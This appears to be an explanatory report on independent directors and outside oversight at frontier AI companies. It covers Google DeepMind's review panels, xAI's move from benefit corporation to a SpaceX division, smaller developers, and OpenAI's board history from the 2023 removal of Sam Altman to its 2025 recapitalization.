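# Independent directors on the boards of frontier AI companies

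## What is an independent director, and what outside oversight do Google, xAI and smaller developers have?

An independent director is a voting member of a company's board who does not work for the company and has no financial tie to it that the applicable rules forbid. Most large listed companies have several. They matter more at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, because a director with nothing to gain from the next product launch may be one of the few people with both the legal power and the freedom to vote against it. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote versions of this idea into their legal structures. Google and most smaller developers did not, although Google experimented with outside advisers for several years. xAI was founded with a legal commitment to the public but later dropped it.

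### Directors, observers and advisers

The board hires the chief executive, can fire them, and approves decisions too large for management to make alone, such as a sale of the company. Investors often have seats on it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms ask for board seats in return for their money because investing in a start-up is risky. An investor director has a full vote and usually works for the fund. A board observer can attend meetings and read the board papers but cannot vote (Microsoft had such a seat at OpenAI, and Apple was expected to get one). Members of an advisory panel have even less power, since they only give opinions, which the company is free to ignore.

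Directors of an ordinary US corporation owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so a director who wants to give up revenue for safety has to argue that shareholders will be better off in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation, or PBC, have more discretion. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's nonprofit board, described a PBC in Cheddar's *OpenAI reverses course* as a company that must consider both its shareholders and its mission. The directors largely decide how much weight to give each.

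People use "independent" to mean at least three things. A director may have no job at the company and no business with it, or may own none of its shares. A director may also owe the seat to somebody other than the chief executive, which is what Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to achieve. Stock exchange rules deal mainly with jobs and business ties. On Nasdaq, a director who owns shares can still count as independent. Nasdaq also requires independent directors to handle nominations, but a company that one person controls can opt out of that rule.

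### Google: advice without votes

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and promised it an ethics board as part of the deal. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reports that the board convened in early 2016, but that its members and the subjects they discussed were still not publicly known more than a year later. DeepMind was then launching a separate research unit called Ethics & Society. There is no public record of a member of the ethics board objecting to anything, and without a list of names outsiders cannot tell whether the members were independent in any of the three senses.

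DeepMind's managers wanted much more than a panel, and they negotiated with Google for a structure that would have given the laboratory real autonomy. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The managers proposed, among other things, a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to the Journal, they reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021, seven years after the acquisition. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work. Most of the reviewers would therefore be employees of the company under review, and would fail even the loosest test of independence.

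Google's most serious attempt at outside scrutiny covered only a small part of DeepMind. In February 2016 the laboratory set up DeepMind Health, which worked with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and built an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about patients with kidney injury. It announced an Independent Review Panel at the same time. In its first annual report the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) named nine members:

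- Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot and patient safety campaigner
- Elisabeth Buggins
- Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist
- Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet
- Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired the panel by 2018
- Donal O'Donoghue, a professor and kidney specialist
- Matthew Taylor
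- John Tooke, a professor of medicine

The panel had more resources and freedom than most advisers get. It met four times a year and looked at data-sharing agreements, security and products, according to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. It had its own budget. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that members had broad access to the unit's work and did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so they could tell the public what they found. Huppert called the arrangement unusual and brave for a commercial company, and knew of only one other like it, at the identity-checking firm Yoti. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the panel's access was "unfettered" and urged other companies to copy the model.

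In its first report, the panel concluded that, as far as members could tell, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google. It also warned that the public might still suspect otherwise, which could delay useful work (Digital Health News, *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). In a tougher second report, the panel questioned the unit's business model, its relationship with Alphabet and its potential to become a monopoly (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). It also drew up 12 principles of ethical conduct for companies working in health. King (2018) replied for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the panel's "robust challenges make us better".

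But the panel could do little more than publish its findings and make recommendations. It had no vote on products or contracts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, could require changes, and did so in July 2017 after ruling that the Royal Free, the London hospital trust working with DeepMind, had broken data protection law in handing over some 1.6 million patient records.

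The panel could not prevent its own closure either. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the Streams team into a new division, Google Health. The panel had been set up to review a semi-separate British unit, so it no longer had an obvious place. Google discussed restructuring it and then shut it down, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Members had reportedly come to doubt their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. These doubts conflict with Shah's praise, but both are probably fair descriptions of different times. An outsider reading the panel's terms in its early days would have seen generous access, and the members found out later how it worked in practice.

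By then a larger experiment had failed much faster. On March 26, 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions arising under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members and planned four meetings that year:

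| Member | Background in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioral economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| De Kai | Computer scientist, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a start-up working on automation and data in energy and defense |
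| Joanna Bryson | AI researcher, University of Bath |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of information, University of Oxford |
| William Joseph Burns | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former US diplomat |

The objections were more about the council's members than its powers. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and her organization's position on climate change. The choice of Gibbens reopened an argument among staff about military uses of Google's AI. Acquisti withdrew. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". The company said it was "going back to the drawing board" and promised to find other ways of getting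 outside opinions. Piper (2019), who broke the news in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, noted that the council would have considered AI's uses by authoritarian states and the military. It is hard to say how much it could have done about either, but it would have struggled even without the dispute, since its eight members would have met only four times a year, had no vote and served at Google's invitation.

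No outside body is publicly known to have formal power over Google DeepMind alone. The laboratory's internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which executives chair, reviews research and products. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Most of the board's members count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and they could in principle replace Pichai or refuse to fund a project. But they oversee DeepMind as one part of a very large advertising, cloud and software business, and because Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, they have no separate mission to weigh against shareholders' interests. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also sit on the board and together hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes, so a director who wanted to stop a DeepMind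 project against their wishes could lose the seat at the next annual election.

### xAI: from benefit corporation to a division of SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company started with a stronger legal promise than Google ever made. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business registry, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the stated aim of making a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that Nevada law requires such a company to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. These requirements did not put an outsider on the board, and press reports that spring named Musk as the only director.

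xAI dropped its benefit status in May 2024, after about 14 months, without announcing it, and had not delivered the annual impact reports while it held the status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which drew on CNBC's reporting. A year later Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation (PBC). In spring 2025, when xAI had been an ordinary corporation for most of a year, Fan and Nguyen grouped it with Anthropic as companies whose structures grew out of concern about AI safety. A PBC's controlling owner can usually turn it back into a normal company, and if nobody with a vote objects, outsiders may not notice for months.

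xAI then acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that June. SpaceX's directors therefore now oversee the developer of the Grok models, and most of them joined the board to oversee a maker of rockets and satellites.

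The prospectus named eight directors: Musk, his deputy Gwynne Shotwell and six people from outside management. A seventh outsider, Roelof Botha, joined on June 16, 2026, days after the listing. The ties below, except Botha's, come from the prospectus and from Reuters' *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* (2026).

| Outside director | Joined the board | Ties to Musk or SpaceX | Independent, in the board's view? |
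|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Co-founder of PayPal; runs Gigafund, which invests heavily in SpaceX-related companies | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Venture capitalist; Tesla director until 2020 | Yes |
| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | Runs Valor, a private equity firm with large leasing deals with xAI; former Tesla director | No |
| Donald Harrison | 2015 | Senior Google executive; Google is an investor in SpaceX | Yes |
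| Ira Ehrenpreis | February 2026 | Tesla director and longtime Tesla investor | Yes |
| Randy Glein | February 2026 | Co-founder of DFJ Growth, a venture capital firm; SpaceX board observer from 2009 | Yes |
| Roelof Botha | June 2026 | Former leader of Sequoia, a SpaceX investor; PayPal's finance chief when Musk was there | Yes |

Five of SpaceX's original eight directors were independent by Nasdaq's definition. SpaceX did not need this majority because it is a controlled company, meaning that one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) reported before the listing that the company would use that status to avoid any duty to keep an independent majority. SpaceX also planned to put Gracias on the committee that handles pay and nominations, though the board had not found him independent. Valor's three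 agreements to lease AI infrastructure with xAI subsidiaries total about $20.2 billion.

These directors look much less independent in the other two senses. Several run funds that profit when Musk's companies do. SpaceX reported that payments between it and Harrison's employer, Google, had stayed below the greater of $200,000 or 5 percent of revenue in each of the past three years. That business test can be generous, because 5 percent of revenue is an enormous sum for companies of this size. Google also competes with xAI, so Harrison represents an investor and is an executive of a company that is both a business partner and a rival. Nosek also has a link to Google, since he sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it.

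Botha comes closest to the usual idea of an outsider. SpaceX (2026) announced him as an independent director and a member of the audit committee, and Fortune's *PayPal Mafia member and ex-Sequoia steward Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (2026) reported that he has no personal financial stake in the company. He and Musk reportedly clashed at PayPal over culture and software, which might support the case for his independence. But The Next Web's *Sequoia's Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* pointed to his two decades at Sequoia, a family member on the payroll and his quarter-century acquaintance with Musk.

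All seven depend on Musk's votes for their seats. SpaceX has two main classes of shares, and Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which made five of the first eight. All shareholders together elect the rest. Musk has enough votes to decide both elections. He also holds a majority of the Class B shares, and only such a majority can remove him from the board or from his leadership posts. The outside directors at xAI's parent therefore lack a board's most basic power, which is to dismiss the person in charge.

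In June, before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include big pension funds, wrote to the company to object to its exemptions from board independence rules and to the lack of any date on which Musk's extra votes would expire (CII, 2026). Some companies with two classes of shares set such a date.

SpaceX's plans do not include a board safety committee. The company described one committee for audit and another for pay and nominations, and left the oversight of risk to the full board and its committees. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to make AI start-ups form a board-level safety committee. This would have the most effect at companies like SpaceX, where nothing in the structure requires directors to consider safety. Neither the directors' biographies in the prospectus nor Reuters' profiles mention work on AI safety, and no public statement on the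 subject by any of the seven directors was found.

### Smaller developers

Meta is much larger than the other companies below, but like them it has no outside body with power over its AI work. As a listed company, it has to name its directors. The others have disclosed far less, and most of the names that are public came out when an investor joined the board after a funding round.

| Company | Known outside directors | Who chose them | Board committee on AI safety |
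|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Most of the board in 2025, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | None known; it has committees for audit and risk and for privacy |
| Mistral | No full list public; Anjney Midha joined in 2023 while at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | An investor, in Midha's case | Nothing public |
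| Cohere | No full list public; Mike Volpi joined in 2021 while at the venture firm Index Ventures | An investor, in Volpi's case | Nothing public |
| Inflection | No independent director publicly known; Reid Hoffman, an early board member, is a co-founder and investor | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |

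## Who were OpenAI's first outside directors, and why did they remove Sam Altman?

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its early board than these smaller developers have about theirs. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits have to name their directors in public tax filings. Thirteen people had held board seats by November 2023, when four of them dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, they agreed to let him return.

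### The board from 2015 to 2023

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and the tax filings on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page. Others come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, for which Loeber searched archived web pages and online profiles the day after Altman's removal.

| Director | On the board | How they came to the seat | Why they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 to November 2023 | Co-founder and first co-chair | Four other directors dismissed him |
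| Elon Musk | December 2015 to February 2018 | Co-founder, first co-chair and donor | OpenAI cited a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work |
| Chris Clark | By 2016, to 2017 or early 2018 | OpenAI's chief operating officer | No public reason |
| Greg Brockman | By 2017, to November 2023 | Co-founder and executive, later chairman | The same four directors removed him |
| Ilya Sutskever | By 2017, to November 2023 | Co-founder and head of research | Gave up the seat when Altman returned |
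| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to late 2021 | Came with a grant from Open Philanthropy | His wife had helped found Anthropic, a competitor |
| Reid Hoffman | 2018 to early 2023 | Co-founder of LinkedIn and OpenAI donor | Possible conflicts with his other investments |
| Adam D'Angelo | From April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Stayed through the crisis |
| Tasha McCauley | 2018 to November 2023 | Technology entrepreneur | Gave up the seat when Altman returned |
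| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to 2019 | Had worked at a venture capital firm | No public reason |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020, to early 2023 | Former adviser to OpenAI | No public reason |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to mid-2023 | Former Republican congressman | Ran for president |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Gave up the seat when Altman returned |

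OpenAI explained some of its choices of directors. It said it picked Hurd, who had coauthored legislation on a national AI strategy, because it wanted expertise in public policy as well as technology (OpenAI, 2021). When OpenAI announced Toner's appointment, Brockman praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks (OpenAI, 2021). Loeber found no such announcement for Hoffman, Yoon or McCauley, and Zilis's name simply appeared in a list of directors in March 2019.

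OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of why Musk left. OpenAI (2018) said he was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest and would continue to donate and advise. After he sued, OpenAI said he had left because he did not get majority equity and full control.

No one outside the board had a formal say in these appointments. OpenAI reported in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 that the directors elect the directors, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had votes on who would supervise them. OpenAI also reported that the outside directors worked an average of three hours a week. Most of them received no pay, but Zilis got $200,000 in 2020, and she and Hurd got $75,000 each in 2022.

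### What Open Philanthropy wanted for $30 million

Karnofsky's seat is the best documented because Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco grantmaker he led as executive director, published its reasons. OpenAI had approached the grantmaker about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy (2017) instead recommended $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Under this proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

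Open Philanthropy said openly that it was mainly paying for influence, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading companies trying to build AI that could transform the world, and thought that being close to one of them would help it respond to unpredictable events. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret.

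It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication. The disclosure let readers discount the funder's judgment, but Karnofsky would still be overseeing people he was close to.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the writer Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He thought the approval of a prominent safety funder was more valuable to OpenAI than the money. The money mattered too, since OpenAI received about $33 million in contributions in 2017.

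Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but there is little public evidence either way. An anonymous commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and pushed other leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

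Karnofsky left in the fall of 2021, after Daniela and Dario Amodei had helped start Anthropic. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined around the same time, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to replace him. That may be right, but the grant's three-year term had ended by then, and the other directors still had to elect her.

### Who held equity, and who had the votes

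In March 2019 OpenAI created a business that could take investors' money. It capped their returns and put the business under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) announced two rules to protect the mission. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the business at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. These rules covered directors' own stakes but not every kind of tie. Hoffman's charitable foundation, for example, was an investor in the new business while he sat on the board.

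By 2023 OpenAI's independent directors held no equity. The rule against holding it was meant to ensure that they would lose no money if a decision hurt the company's value. Employees and investors did have money at stake, but they had no vote on the board.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, six of them outsiders, and it took five votes to dismiss the chief executive. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd then left within a few months of each other, and The New York Times later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. The board now had three executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner), so a majority was four votes.

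The outside directors had lost voting power as a group. Five of the original six could have dismissed Altman without any executive's vote. The remaining three could only force a tie, so they needed Sutskever's vote, which gave them a bare majority.

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. Another director might have changed someone's mind, but the four who removed Altman would still have been a majority of seven. Two of the departed directors would have had to stay and side with Altman and Brockman to produce a tie.

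He also questioned how independent Toner and McCauley were of each other. Both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. Two of the three outsiders therefore came from the same fairly small intellectual circle, though this gave neither of them a financial interest in Altman's removal.

### November 17 to 22, 2023

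Sutskever had been building a case against Altman for about a year, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time". He then took his concerns to the outside directors and sent them a 52-page memo. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he did not send the memo to the full board.

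Toner was already at odds with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper suggesting that the launch of ChatGPT pushed rivals to rush their safety reviews, and Altman reportedly objected to it (CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*).

On Friday, November 17, the four directors announced that they had removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to keep his job, but he quit the same day.

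Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. He too wanted evidence of Altman's wrongdoing and threatened to resign without it, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late that night Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

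On Monday, November 20, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

The letter worked because the directors could not make researchers stay, and Microsoft had removed most of the personal risk of leaving. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* credits Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return, and treats that return as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted from its original commitments.

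The two sides reached a deal late on November 21 in California, which was already November 22 in much of the world. OpenAI confirmed the terms a week later:

- Altman came back as chief executive, and Brockman also returned, but neither regained his board seat.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.
- D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on an initial board of three.
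- Microsoft got a nonvoting observer.
- A committee of the new board would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

Altman wrote in his message to staff that the company had lost no employees and that Microsoft's leaders had been ready to take on everyone.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers made up the committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

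Some of the findings favored the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters the review had also found that they acted in good faith.

But WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in their announcement. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

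The review deserves some weight because it drew on far more evidence than outsiders have seen. But the two committee members who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the report.

### What the former directors said later

Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024 on a podcast, the TED AI Show (Fortune, 2024). The same month, she and McCauley published an article in The Economist. Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine a few days later, rejecting the former directors' account and saying that they had found Altman forthcoming and collegial over six months of close contact.

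Two years later, much of the dispute came up again under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to a jury in California in spring 2026.

Toner's best-known claim is that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for months. That may explain why management did not think to tell the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner. She repeated the claim in her testimony, and Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that she had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed".

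Toner also said Altman had presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. OpenAI described his ownership as a temporary arrangement, and he gave it up in 2024. WilmerHale's published findings do not mention the fund.

More seriously, Toner alleged that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Taylor and Summers pointed to WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal. That finding is compatible with Toner's allegation, which was about Altman's honesty rather than a particular dangerous product. Murati's testimony gives Toner some support. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal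 safety board. But he said this to a fellow executive, so it doesn't prove what he told the directors.

In The Economist, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had come to the board with grave concerns, including that Altman fostered "a toxic culture of lying". This is the claim that the trial did most to support:

- Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).
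- Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI. He still regretted the way things had gone, but he did not take back the substance of his complaint.
- A former director who had voted for the removal repeated the charge of a toxic culture in recorded testimony, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

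These witnesses are not fully independent of one another, because Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman well before the vote. Altman denied the charge under oath. He called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Toner's last major claim was that after her October 2023 paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Neither WilmerHale's published findings nor the press accounts of the testimony above establish whether this is true.

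Toner told the jury there had been "no single cause" for the firing but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers played depositions by McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment was necessary (The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit federal jury hears of corporate fracture* (2026)). The testimony also undercuts the popular idea that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous breakthrough or to halt commercialization.

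OpenAI avoided losing the lawsuit over its nonprofit mission, according to a Philadelphia Inquirer headline of May 21, 2026 that Charity Navigator lists. The outcome does not show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because that was not at issue in the case.

### Their views on AI risk and self-governance

Toner and McCauley say they started out cautiously optimistic. In The Economist, they recalled hoping that OpenAI's structure could become a model for other companies, but they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They wanted governments to regulate AI, though they warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and that policymakers should not let the leading developers write them. The article appears to be McCauley's main public statement on the subject.

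Karnofsky has put more faith in companies' promises, at least as a first step. He has said that, all else being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. In an October 2023 essay, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development. Since it wasn't, he favored commitments by companies to add protections or stop once their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. He saw these commitments as groundwork for regulation, not a replacement for it. He joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, so he now has a professional interest in whether such commitments work.

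Toner has spoken more often, and her concern about the technology has remained fairly steady. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the leading companies were serious about building AI as capable as people, and that many insiders thought they could succeed within 10 or 20 years. She asked for transparency requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections. In 2025 she argued in her newsletter, Rising Tide, that even skeptics' "long" forecasts had become alarmingly short. But she criticized safety proposals that would put AI under the control of a few institutions, and preferred helping society adapt as dangerous capabilities spread. Her 2026 testimony about ChatGPT illustrates a narrower problem with self-governance. Part-time directors get much of their information from the executive they are supposed to judge.

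## Who sits on OpenAI's boards now, and what can they stop?

OpenAI rebuilt its board after the crisis, growing it from three directors in November 2023 to eleven by September 2026. Since October 2025 it has had two boards, one for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and nine people sit on both boards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the formal power to stop the company from releasing a model.

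### The directors since November 2023

| Director | Background | Joined | Position as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | April 2018 | Both boards |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | November 2023 | Chairs both boards |
| Larry Summers | Economist and former US Treasury secretary | November 2023 | Resigned in November 2025 |
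| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned in March 2024 | Both boards |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart | March 2024 | Left in 2025 after taking an executive job at OpenAI |
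| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | June 2024 | Both boards |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | January 2025 | Both boards |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | July 2026 | Both boards |
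| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the US bank BNY | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | September 2026 | Foundation only |

D'Angelo, who has served for more than eight years, is the only outside director left from before the crisis. Summers resigned days after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

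The directors have mostly chosen one another. Altman's side and the outgoing board settled on Taylor and Summers while negotiating his return. Altman then rejoined the board alongside Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, whom OpenAI presented as experienced leaders of global organizations. Since then, he has had a vote on new members. Government officials had some influence on Christiano's appointment because they had required OpenAI to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board.

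### Objections to the choices

Nakasone's appointment drew the loudest protest. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA surveillance secrets in 2013, called it a betrayal of everyone's rights and told people never to trust OpenAI. The company replied that Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity would help it protect its systems. This is a reasonable answer, since foreign governments may want to steal OpenAI's models, but it does not address Snowden's fear that OpenAI would help intelligence agencies get users' data. There is no public evidence that Nakasone has helped them do this.

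Business ties affect more of the directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counted six of the ten directors then in office with commercial links to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.
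- Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A data center fund does better when AI companies expand quickly, while a bank that uses ChatGPT has little to gain from a reckless product launch. Taylor said in 2023 that he would recuse himself where OpenAI's business overlapped with his own. The OpenAI Foundation defended the choice of Vélez and Vince by saying that both had led large institutions through technological change. Dina (2026) connected their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027 in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

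### The observer seats

Microsoft held an observer seat for about eight months. Altman's removal had surprised the company, even though it had invested billions in OpenAI. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, filled the seat. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that the seat was unnecessary. Antitrust authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were looking at Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI at the time, which probably made the seat less attractive.

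Apple had just agreed to put ChatGPT into its products, and the press reported that month that Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, would soon become an observer also. He never took the seat. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. She had standing because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, intervened.

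The structure that took effect in October 2025 works as follows:

1. The old for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit.
2. The Foundation got about 26 percent of the business, then worth some $130 billion, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.
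3. The Foundation also holds special shares, called Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Its control therefore does not depend on owning most of the company.
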